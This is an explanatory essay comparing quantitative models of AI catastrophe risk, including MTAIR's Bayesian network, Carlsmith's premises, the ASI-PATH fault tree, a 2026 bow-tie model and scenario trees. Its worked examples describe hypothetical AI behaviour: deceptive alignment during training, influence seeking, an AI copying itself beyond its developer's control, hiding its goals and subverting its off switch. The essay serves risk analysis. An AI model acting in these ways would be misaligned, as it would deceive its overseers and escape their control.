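| Safety agendas | Will particular lines of research succeed in time? | Misalignment |
| Failure modes | Which combinations of these lead to catastrophe? | Final probabilities |

The first part draws on five analogies: human evolution, human culture, the brain, machine learning and the history of AI. Each supplies claims, such as that the human cortex has much the same structure throughout. The model uses three probabilities for each claim: that it is true, that it would be true if intelligence were easy to improve, and that it would be true if intelligence were hard to improve. Separating the first from the other two lets neuroscientists assess the claim about the cortex without knowing what it implies for machines. The calculation then assumes that the claims are independent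 given whether intelligence is easy or hard to improve, but some of them probably aren't. The uniformity of the cortex and the small size of the human genome are both reasons to think the brain runs on a simple algorithm, so treating them as independent risks counting the same evidence twice.

The model estimates HLMI's arrival date as a weighted average of several forecasting methods. One method considers possible technical routes, such as extending deep learning or copying a human brain in software. A route is available once both its hardware and its software are ready, and HLMI arrives when the first route becomes available. This structure combines "and" with "or", which a premise chain does not, but it introduces biases. Taking the earliest date among the routes tends to pick one that was estimated too early, while taking the later of the hardware and software dates tends to pick one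 that was estimated too late. The team noted that these biases work in opposite directions and corrected neither because it could not tell which was larger.

Like any Bayesian network, the map has no loops, so it leaves out some feedback that could matter a great deal, such as early AI speeding up economic growth, which then funds more AI.

Learned optimization is the possibility that a training process will produce a system with goals of its own. Natural selection similarly produced humans, who pursue pleasure even when it doesn't help them reproduce. An AI system with its own goals might behave well during training only so that people will deploy it.

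The part on safety agendas is the least finished. It covers three lines of research, including iterated distillation and amplification, in which people working with AI assistants produce the training data for more capable assistants. In the map, this approach succeeds only if three conditions hold:

- the research finishes before HLMI arrives;
- the method is cheap and capable enough to compete with less safe ones;
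- a system that fully met its training objective would be trying to do what its overseers want.

The team did not know how to estimate how long such research takes or how to credit partial success. It also found that researchers pursuing some agendas had never clearly explained how their work would reduce the risk.

### From agency to catastrophe

Whether HLMI will be an agent is one of the oldest disputes in the field. Some researchers expect a system that chooses its actions to achieve goals, while others expect something more like a collection of tools. In the map, this disagreement affects the probability of catastrophe through the following steps:

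1. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, a capable agent will usually try to gain resources and influence, because these help with almost any goal. The more HLMI resembles such an agent, the more likely it is to seek influence.
2. People are less likely to notice and correct misbehaviour in a system that seeks influence. HLMI counts as misaligned if somebody builds it, nobody has aligned it beforehand and people cannot correct it afterwards.
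3. A system that seeks influence is also more likely to pursue a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody can stop the project that has it. A project here means the AI together with any people who direct it.
4. A catastrophe follows if the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage and is misaligned.

Influence seeking is thus a common cause of both conditions in the last step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HLMI has a 50% chance of seeking influence. If it does, the leading project has a 60% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. If it does not, the chances are 20% and 10%. Assuming nothing else links the two conditions, their joint probability is:

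0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.16

The marginal probabilities are 40% and 30%, and multiplying them would give only 12%. Takeoff speed is another common cause of both conditions, since rapid progress leaves less time to catch misbehaviour and tends to widen the leader's lead.

The map also includes other routes to catastrophe. The people in charge of the leading project might tell an obedient system to take over. If no project dominates, society might come to depend on many systems that pursue slightly wrong goals, or on systems that seek influence and then fail together. Competition between obedient systems with rival owners might also destroy most of what people value. Carlsmith's premises do not cover this last route because it requires no misaligned AI.

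This part of the map has serious gaps. The team had not finished the module that determines whether HLMI will be an agent and never explained it in the posts, so the path above starts from a variable with no published reasoning behind it. The team also thought the map's logic here was too all-or-nothing. For example, it allows no recovery from a temporary loss of control and no world in which aligned systems help restrain misaligned ones.

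### Arrows that need not show causes

An arrow in the map means that information about one variable should change the probability of another, whether or not one causes the other. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), by team members Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth, gives an example in which the expected arrival date of HLMI informs the estimate of how many breakthroughs are still needed. If HLMI is coming soon, few breakthroughs can remain, so each is a larger share of the problem and the last is more likely to cause a sudden jump in ability. The causal order is the reverse, since HLMI would come soon because few breakthroughs were needed.

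This makes no difference to a forecast, but it matters for judging interventions. Suppose governments restrict the supply of chips and thereby delay HLMI by ten years. If someone enters the later date in the map, the estimated number of remaining breakthroughs rises and the probability of a sudden jump falls. This benefit is spurious, because the restriction has not changed how many breakthroughs HLMI requires.

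Ignoring the arrows into the changed variable does not help here as it did in the previous section's subsidy example, because the misleading arrow leads out of the variable. The map draws causal and merely informative links the same way, so anyone using it to assess a policy would have to check whether each arrow along the path is causal.

This problem affects some practical questions less. For example, the team wanted to know how the value of an alignment strategy changes if hardware progress is about to accelerate. Here the hardware assumption is a belief about the world, which the map can handle, and the arrow from successful alignment research to aligned systems is plausibly causal.

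### The plan to add numbers

The team intended to collect probabilities from experts, combine them with weights and recalculate the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Users could substitute their own estimates. The software could already do this, and the team had built a dashboard for it. But *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2021), the eighth post in the series, explains why the team was not yet ready to ask outside experts for their probabilities.

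One obstacle was that experts use the same words for different things. If researchers disagree about what learned optimization is, they will be estimating the probability of different events. People who don't already worry about learned optimization may be unable to answer usefully, which would bias the sample towards those who do. Choosing experts was also difficult because some questions require expertise in AI safety and others in cognitive science or evolutionary biology, and good general forecasters may give more accurate probabilities than any of these specialists.

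The team therefore began with concepts. One exercise was pile sorting, in which participants group cards labeled with AI safety terms and explain their choices as they go. The team had tried this internally but not with outside experts, and the only good way it had found to summarize the results was long discussion. It also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as how far to trust long-term forecasts or the structure of the map itself. It acknowledged that the conceptual map might be more valuable than any numbers.

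Englander confirmed in a comment that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or begun formal elicitation. The abstract of the 2022 report describes software that can incorporate probability estimates, but gives no estimate of the risk.

The size of the task helps explain this. Whether HLMI will be spread among many projects, for example, depends on at least six considerations, including how easily laggards can imitate the leader and whether developers keep their innovations secret. If each of the six were a true-or-false parent, this one variable would need a table of 64 probabilities, while Carlsmith's whole estimate needs six. Formulas and logic gates can shorten such tables, but somebody has to choose and defend those formulas and gates.

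### The 2023 model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) contains the project's first published calculation of catastrophic risk. It presents an interactive Analytica model with about 150 objects, some of which document considerations for the user but play no part in the calculation. The model is built around Carlsmith's six premises. Users can enter their own probabilities or select those of the AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report.

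The reviewers' median estimate is 9.15%, but individual estimates differ greatly. Some results are blank because those reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, so the median includes only those who were willing to answer in his terms.

The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise, to show how widely expert opinion varies. When it draws values from all six distributions and multiplies them, about a tenth of the results are above 17% and a twentieth are above 27%. In another graph in the same post, which may use a different selection of reviewers, half the results are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%.

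These draws are independent, so a single result may combine one reviewer's pessimism about alignment with another's confidence that people would contain the damage. Real reviewers are probably more consistent. If half of them answered 90% to all six questions and the other half answered 50%, their totals would be 53% and 1.6%, which average 27%. If the program instead picked a reviewer at random for each question, the totals would average only 12%. A random mixture is also likely to include at least one very low answer, which makes the whole product small. This helps explain how half the results can fall below 1%. The team says that the inputs are probably correlated but does not estimate how strongly. Drawing them independently is therefore another form of the error of multiplying marginal probabilities, even if each reviewer conditioned the premises correctly.

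The remaining inputs represent the outside view, forecasters' term for judging an argument by how similar cases have turned out rather than by its individual steps. Past predictions of extinction and of transformative technologies have often been wrong, which counts against the argument, but humans have displaced many less intelligent species, which supports it. Users decide how much risk these cases imply and how much weight to give them. In a simple weighted average, 9.15% from the premises and 1% from the outside view would give 7.1% if the premises had three times the weight, and 5.1% if the weights were equal. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which give the outside view more influence than the default setting did.

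The project was designed to improve on simple arguments, but its first result came from a chain of premises. Carlsmith's premises came with estimates from him and his reviewers, while the full map had none. The team also found it very hard to merge different arguments about AI risk into one model, because they often rest on incompatible concepts. It hoped to build several models and treat them as competing experts. These difficulties do not suggest that six premises describe the danger better than the map does. The project had the software and mathematics for a larger model, but it lacked agreed questions and people's answers to them.

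No version of the full map with elicited probabilities appears to have followed. Later work on extracting networks from texts automatically also uses Carlsmith's argument. It is the main complex case in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis that builds on MTAIR, because Carlsmith states his probabilities and conditions so clearly. This clarity makes the argument a good test case, but it also means that the arguments easiest to turn into networks are those that already have the form of a chain.

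Workshop participants criticized the premises themselves. Premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage before humanity loses control, but an AI system might gain power by manipulation and economic pressure, or because people gave it power legally. Under premise 3, aligned systems are much harder to build, but careful developers might still build some. Estimating premise 4 therefore requires averaging over very different worlds. In some, aligned systems are already helping defend humanity, or earlier accidents have led to strong controls. In others, a misaligned system improves too quickly for anyone to respond. The full map has variables for takeoff speed, whereas users of the 2023 model must do this averaging in their heads.

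Readers of the 2023 post also discussed whether the economist Tyler Cowen would accept it as a real mathematical model of the risk. One predicted that he would want something closer to an economic model, deriving the behaviour of AI companies, regulators and hackers from their incentives instead of relying on experts' probabilities. A defender of the model replied that nobody estimates the chance of a war over Taiwan with equations alone. On that view, formal models are suited to the technical questions, and war games and expert judgement to the political ones.

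### Locating disagreements without numbers

The team argues that the map is useful even if it is not quantified. A shared map can show whether people who disagree about the risk differ over a number, such as the year HLMI will arrive, or over something more basic, such as whether AI will be aligned by default. For example, Martin and Eth compare the views on takeoff of Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and a generic sceptic.

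| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI that improves AI cause explosive growth in ability? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will ability jump suddenly around HLMI for other reasons? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant slower doublings first | Ever faster, after doublings that take about a year | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
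| Will many projects have comparable HLMI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano agrees with Hanson, against Yudkowsky, that there will be no sudden jump and that power will be spread among many projects, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will eventually cause explosive growth. The team traces much of this dispute to how hard it is to improve intelligence near the human level, a question on which evidence from evolution, the brain and machine learning has some bearing. This clarifies the dispute without requiring probabilities.

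Ambiguous questions can also cause a map to misplace a disagreement. One reader objected to a variable for whether machine learning shows that intelligence is easy to improve. People who think researchers have already found the crucial insight would answer yes, while those who think existing methods are a dead end and the insight is still to come would answer no. Both groups may expect a fast takeoff, but their answers would push the model's estimate in opposite directions. The team agreed with most of the objection and said later parts of the map dealt with the distinction.

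The 2023 post cites a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara as evidence that models can help people settle disagreements. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organizations agreed on a plan, which California later wrote into law. The example is encouraging, but those organizations were deciding what to do with structures that already existed, and researchers who disagree about HLMI have no such common object to examine.

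Some disagreements may not be about any of the map's hypotheses. In a forecasting tournament mentioned in the 2023 post, superforecasters and AI safety experts still disagreed about the risk after long discussion, although they agreed on many predictions about how AI would develop. The superforecasters seem to have distrusted long, abstract arguments about catastrophe in general. Users of the 2023 model can express that distrust by giving more weight to the outside view. Doing so lowers their estimate if their outside view is the less alarming one, but it does not give the two sides a premise to investigate together.

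## Fault trees and event trees of AI catastrophe

The MTAIR map combined "and" with "or" to describe how a catastrophe might come about. Safety engineers have long had a standard notation for this, the fault tree. The nuclear industry took up fault trees in the 1960s, after engineers had used them to develop the Minuteman missile, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two researchers later applied fault trees to superintelligent AI.

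### AND gates, OR gates and cut sets

A fault tree starts with the bad outcome, called the top event, and works down through gates to its possible causes. An event above an AND gate happens only if every event below the gate happens. An event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. For independent events with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the formulas are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

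OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula multiplies together each event's chance of not happening to get the chance that none happens, then subtracts that from 1.

A premise chain is a fault tree with a single AND gate. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) gives a simple example with more structure. In this example, catastrophe requires that superintelligence is physically possible, that somebody builds it, that it gains a decisive strategic advantage and that it acts unsafely. The second condition has an OR gate below it, because people might build a superintelligence directly or build a "seed" AI that designs ever more intelligent successors. The last has an AND gate, because the system acts unsafely only if it has unsafe goals and nothing deters it from pursuing them.

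A minimal cut set is a set of bottom-level events that is enough to cause the top event, but not if any one of them is missing. Carlsmith's chain has one minimal cut set, which contains all six premises. Barrett and Baum's tree has two, which differ only in how the superintelligence comes about. Listing the cut sets helps in choosing precautions. Deterring the AI would block both sets, while a ban on seed AI would leave direct construction possible.

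Adding the probabilities of cut sets overstates the total when the sets can occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four conditions common to both sets have a joint probability of 18%, that people build a superintelligence directly with probability 10%, and that they do so through a seed AI with probability 30%. The two sets then have probabilities of 1.8% and 5.4%, which add up to 7.2%. This sum double-counts the cases in which people do both, so the correct total is 18% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or 6.7%. Reactor engineers often ignore this difference, which is tiny when every cut set is rare, but the probabilities in AI models are seldom that small.

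### Working forwards from an event

An event tree starts with an event and branches at each later question until it reaches a set of outcomes. Barrett and Baum use one to represent whether superintelligence is possible, and another to spread the probability of a decisive breakthrough over the years from 2015 to 2100. An event tree can also follow the response to an accident. In a hypothetical case, an AI system starts copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. The developer has an 80% chance of noticing. It has a 90% chance of shutting the system down if it notices and a 20% chance if it does not.

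| Developer notices? | Shutdown succeeds? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72% |
| Yes | No | 8% |
| No | Yes | 4% |
| No | No | 16% |

The outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to 100%. The system escapes shutdown 24% of the time. Each branch's probability is conditional on the path that leads to it, so the tree shows how the two failures depend on each other. A premise chain is the single path through such a tree on which every premise is true.

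A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree. A fault tree on the left leads to a central event, such as a loss of control, and an event tree on the right leads from that event to its consequences. Analysts usually mark safeguards, called barriers, on both sides. Those on the left might prevent the central event, and those on the right might limit the harm.

### Correlation works in opposite directions

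Suppose that three routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 10%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, and the chance that all three occur is 0.1%. Now suppose that they share a common cause, which is true with probability 20%. Each route has a probability of 40% if the common cause is true and 2.5% if it is false. The marginal probability of each route is still 10%, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1, but the results at the gates change:

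At least one: 0.2 × (1 − 0.6³) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.975³) = 0.215

All three: 0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.025³ = 0.013

The common cause lowers the probability at an OR gate from 27.1% to 21.5% and raises it at an AND gate from 0.1% to 1.3%. An average of 0.3 routes occur with or without the common cause, so if routes occur together more often, the chance that none occurs must be higher. The chance of at least one route would be only 10% if all three always occurred together, and 30% if they were mutually exclusive.

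In a model of AI risk, an OR gate usually joins different routes to catastrophe, and an AND gate joins safeguards that must all fail. Treating positively correlated events as independent therefore exaggerates both the danger of having many routes and the protection from having many safeguards. A tree with both kinds of gate can overestimate or underestimate the risk, and only a calculation can show which.

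### Common causes and the Reactor Safety Study

The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. Their control cables were not kept apart, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five systems (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). Engineers account for this possibility by adding the common cause to the tree as a separate event.

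Suppose each of five cooling systems has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. But suppose 5% of each system's failures come from a fire that disables all of them. The engineer gives this fire a probability of 5% × 1%, or one in 2,000, and uses an OR gate to join it to the event that all five systems fail separately. The chance of losing all cooling is now about one in 2,000, which is five million times higher. Adding a sixth system exposed to the same fire would hardly reduce it. The fire is a minimal cut set with one member. If a common cause makes the failures more likely but not certain, the engineer can calculate the tree once with the cause present and once with it absent, then take a weighted average, as in the example of the three routes.

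Dependence of this kind was one of the main problems with the Reactor Safety Study, the first full-scale use of these methods on nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it, and more than 50 people worked on it for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version in October 1975. The study used event trees to follow accidents through a reactor and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail.

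In 1977 the commission asked an outside group to review the study. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the ranges of uncertainty were too narrow (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). It blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. It also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes, which can disable many systems at once, added almost nothing to the risk. But the study also ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which biased its estimates toward pessimism.

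Slovic and colleagues add that the study set its ranges by a method known to produce overconfidence. In experiments, ranges that people expected to contain the true value 98% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's figures were at most four times too optimistic and probably quite pessimistic. But the reviewers had objected to the width of the ranges, not to the central estimates that the reply defended.

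The reviewers thought the method itself was sound and wanted the commission to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. Where data were lacking, the reviewers recommended drawing the trees to find out how accidents could unfold and stating the limits of knowledge, without pressure to quantify everything.

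### ASI-PATH

The first detailed fault tree for artificial superintelligence (ASI) also had no numbers. Barrett and Baum built the tree, called ASI-PATH, from the published literature while at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and presented it in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). It covers only AI that improves itself, takes control from humanity and then causes a global catastrophe. The table shows its upper levels and one lower branch.

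| Event | Gate | Events below the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AND | ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage; it acts unsafely |
| ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage | AND | Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence; somebody creates a seed AI; containment fails |
| ASI acts unsafely | AND | Humans fail to make its goals safe; it does not make them safe itself; nothing deters it |
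| Somebody creates a seed AI | OR | A new design; an emulation of a whole human brain; some other kind |
| Somebody emulates a brain | AND | Scanning the brain; turning the scan into a digital model; running the model |

The top two levels of ASI-PATH use only AND gates, so at that depth it is a chain of six premises. The levels below differ from a chain because each premise can become true in several ways.

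The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum use "containment" to include both limits on an AI's self-improvement and measures to hold a superintelligence once it exists. They write that containment fails if the limits "or" the later measures fail, but in the next sentence they explain that an AI gains a decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent "and" nobody contains it. If the limits and the later measures each have an independent 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time with an OR gate and 25% of the time with an AND gate. The AND gate fits their definition better, because the AI can't gain the advantage if either safeguard works.

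In another part of the model, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave the type of gate open. They list four kinds of safety measure that could be built into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves, and openness to further training. Researchers disagree about whether any one of these would be enough or all four are needed, so the model joins them with a gate marked "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, this part of the defence fails 6% of the time when any one measure is enough and 94% of the time when all four are needed. An analyst could assign a probability to each version of the gate and average the results, which would include the uncertainty about the model's structure in the estimate without reducing it.

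The six conditions at the third level are not independent either. As in the MTAIR map, takeoff speed is a common cause, since it affects both whether containment fails and whether the AI's goals are unsafe. But ASI-PATH separates sudden from gradual takeoff only under containment, so anyone who assigns probabilities to the tree has to account for the dependence separately.

Barrett and Baum attach five possible interventions to the tree, such as boards that review risky research and AI systems that police other AI systems. They use an influence diagram, a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions. The arrows show which events each intervention could affect, but without numbers they do not show how much.

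### Using the tree to compare Bostrom and Goertzel

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) produced the first numbers for ASI-PATH in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, where they used it to analyse a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They assigned the probabilities themselves, based on what the two men had written.

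Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about three of the six conditions. Bostrom thinks an AI might pretend to share human values until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel expects it to give itself away before it learns to deceive. Which of them is right affects the chance of containing the AI in time. Bostrom also thinks human values are very hard to instil, whereas Goertzel points out that AI systems are good at learning complicated things. Bostrom expects an AI to protect its goals from change. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, although he accepts that humans might find some versions of those values abhorrent.

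| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight given to Bostrom | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| Humans fail to make the AI's goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90.5% |
| Catastrophe | 51% | 10% | | 25% |

Baum and colleagues chose the weights by judging whose arguments are stronger. They set the other three conditions at 100% for simplicity, but note that the creation of a seed AI is far from certain, so the totals are probably too high. They also warn that some inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude and that both experts might be mistaken.

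With equal weights, the total is 26%, but averaging the two experts' own totals gives 31%. The gap has the same source as the one for Carlsmith's reviewers in the 2023 MTAIR model. The first method treats the conditions as independent questions, while the second assumes that one expert is right about everything. The truth is probably in between, since an expert who is right about how readily AI systems learn human values may also better understand how they deceive.

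The tree is more informative about why the two experts recommend different policies. Bostrom has proposed isolating the scientists who build a superintelligence, while Goertzel thinks that an AI in contact with many people is more likely to turn out well. Baum and colleagues point out that confining an AI makes containment less likely to fail but may make it harder for the AI to learn human values. They do not estimate either effect, but their figures set limits on the size of each.

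On Bostrom's figures, humans have a 90% chance of failing to make the AI's goals safe even without confinement, and confinement can raise that to at most 100%. Confinement is therefore sure to reduce the risk if it lowers the chance of failed containment from 60% to below 54%. On Goertzel's figures, confinement could raise the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 100%, so it is sure to reduce the risk only if it lowers the chance of failed containment from 50% to below 20%. Both calculations assume that confinement does not affect whether the AI improves its own goals. Each expert's policy fits his view of how hard it is to teach an AI human values, and the conclusion would hold under moderate changes to the numbers.

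### The 2026 bow-tie model

A bow-tie model posted in June 2026 estimates the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The probability of each path is the threat's probability multiplied by the probabilities that its barriers fail. The table gives the path probabilities for the model's central values.

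| Threat | Probability of the threat | All its barriers fail | Path to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI subverts its off switch | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse an obedient AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

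The paths add up to 12.4%. The model then replaces each input with a range, draws values at random and repeats the calculation 1,000 times. The median result is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

The inputs come from published books, reports and surveys, not from an elicitation designed for the model. Few of these sources give a probability for the event in question. According to the notes, many of the figures were inferred, with no direct quotation to support them. The 18% for power-seeking, for example, draws on a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of extinction and on Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives to build dangerous systems. The 45% chance that alignment techniques fail rests partly on Carlsmith's 40% for alignment being much harder than misalignment. The model's final figure resembles other expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation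 because some of those estimates were among its inputs.

Adding the paths assumes that the threats are mutually exclusive. An AI that hides its goals to gain power and then disables its off switch would belong to at least three rows of the table. If the threats were mutually exclusive, their probabilities would add up to an 89% chance that one of them arises by 2070. Treating the threats as independent would lower the total only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.8%, because each path has a low probability.

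The assumption that barriers fail independently matters more. Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to understand. If it is hard, let every preventive barrier be 25 percentage points more likely to fail than the model assumes, and if it is easy, 25 points less likely. Each barrier's average failure probability is unchanged, but the probabilities of the six paths now add up to 20.6%. This sum double-counts cases where several threats get through, which are more common when AI is hard to understand. If the threats are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 17.6%. The correlation raises the estimate at the AND gates more than it lowers it at the OR gate, leaving it well above the model's 90% range.

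That range is narrow largely because the program draws every input independently, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. But experts who overestimate one threat may well overestimate the rest. When the model's developers set all six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges, the result fell to about 8.2%. Setting all six to the top raised it to about 17.9%. The published description acknowledges that the model leaves out correlated failures, yet it presents the narrow range as a sign of robustness.

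The right side of the bow-tie has a more basic problem. It lists six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, and rates their severity from 1 to 10. The published description gives an expected severity of 1.85 if humans lose control and concludes that mitigation would work in most cases. But that figure already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives an expected severity of about 14, which is off the scale. The result can exceed 10 because, unlike the outcomes of an event tree, the consequences are not mutually exclusive, and their probabilities given a loss of control add up to about 160%.

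### Branches nobody drew

Fault trees can also mislead by omitting causes. To test whether people notice such omissions, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many out of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw the tree without three of the main branches. If these students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have assigned the whole share of those branches to "all other problems".

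| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, but they still moved only part of the missing share. In a second study with the same pattern, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars failed to start less often overall. This result is especially relevant to AI risk, where people want to know the total risk.

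The "correct" shares in this experiment came from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that a tree's layout changes people's estimates, but not which estimates are more accurate. People may overestimate a branch because it is drawn or underestimate it because it is omitted.

Later researchers found the effect again and disagreed mainly about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that missing causes do not come to mind, that the categories are ambiguous, and that people trust the tree to be complete. They found support for the first, and ambiguity added to the effect. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust enough.

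The mechanics had seen many cars fail to start, so they were better placed than AI experts to list everything that could go wrong. Even engineers with a working machine in front of them find this hard. Bartel describes how statisticians at General Electric tried in 1953 to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster and struggled, partly because they could not imagine all the paths to failure. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be complete. They asked analysts to show with reasonable assurance that whatever they had omitted would add little to the risk, and no one can yet show that for AI.

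ASI-PATH has several boxes for "other" possibilities, such as other kinds of seed AI and other ways for safety measures to fail. The experiments suggest that people would give these boxes too little probability. The 2026 model has no such box for threats. Without its misuse branch, its estimate would have been 10.0% instead of 12.4%, and the remaining diagram would not have shown that about a fifth of the estimated risk was missing. The MTAIR team's map includes a gradual loss of control through economic competition, but neither ASI-PATH nor the 2026 model has a separate route for it.

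## Branching scenarios and the choice of default outcome

A fault tree includes only the routes to catastrophe that its builder has thought of. A scenario tree starts with all possible futures and divides them into branches, so every future belongs somewhere even if nobody has imagined it in detail. The law of total probability combines the branches' probabilities and risks:

P(catastrophe) = P(B₁) × P(catastrophe | B₁) + … + P(Bₙ) × P(catastrophe | Bₙ)

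The branches B₁ to Bₙ must be mutually exclusive, so that the sum counts no future twice, and exhaustive, so that it leaves none out. The total is the average of the branches' risks, weighted by each branch's probability.

The risk of AI takeover can differ widely between branches of a scenario tree. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five ways of handling misalignment, from well supported to almost neglected, and estimates the risk of takeover at 7% in the best case and 75% in the worst. On these figures, the overall risk depends mainly on which branch the world ends up in.

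### How a branch carries correlation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 40% chance of proving hard. The chance of a serious but survivable AI accident is 70% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. An accident makes people more careful, which cuts the later risk by about half.

| Alignment | Accident? | Probability of branch | Risk in branch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
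| Hard | Yes | 28% | 25% | 7.0% |
| Hard | No | 12% | 45% | 5.4% |
| Easy | Yes | 12% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Easy | No | 48% | 2% | 1.0% |

The total is 13.5%. Accidents and catastrophes are both more likely if alignment is hard, but the calculation doesn't need an estimate of how strongly they are correlated, because every figure after the split on alignment difficulty assumes either that alignment is hard or that it isn't.

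The drawback of a scenario tree is the number of branches. Each further two-way split doubles the number of leaves, or final branches, if the builder applies it everywhere. Six splits produce 64 leaves, which need 63 probabilities for the splits and another 64 for the risks. Ten splits produce 1,024 leaves. Builders of Bayesian networks reduce the number of probabilities by leaving out arrows, while builders of scenario trees usually do so by splitting only the branches that seem to matter.

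### The AI Safety Camp map

Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, present a tree of this pruned kind, which they built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp. Users of the online version choose a danger, such as existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years, and then enter their own probabilities. There are four splits:

1. Does AI make the danger more likely?
2. If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
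3. If from one, does that system have an internal model of the danger? A simple missile-warning system that controls nuclear weapons would not.
4. If it has such a model, does it expect the danger to come about, or does it cause the danger by mistake?

Only one side of each split divides again, so the map has five leaves instead of 16. The following table gives invented values for the map.

| Leaf | Probability of branch | Risk in branch | Contribution |
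|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not make the danger more likely | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Several AIs | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
| One AI, no internal model | 4.8% | 5% | 0.2% |
| One AI, expects the danger | 21.6% | 40% | 8.6% |
| One AI, does not expect it | 21.6% | 10% | 2.2% |

The total is 14.6%. If a user resets the map, every value becomes 50%, and so does the total. The total would be 50% with any number of splits, whereas a chain of ten premises at 50% each gives 0.1%. Dividing a tree more finely therefore does not in itself lower the total.

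The map's sensitivity analysis calculates how fast the total changes with each input. For the risk at a leaf, the rate is the probability of reaching that leaf, so raising the risk from several AIs by one percentage point adds 0.32 points to the total in the table. For a split, the rate depends on how much the average risk differs between the two sides. The average risk is 17.8% where AI makes the danger worse and 2% where it does not, so moving one percentage point of probability from the second side to the first adds 0.16 points.

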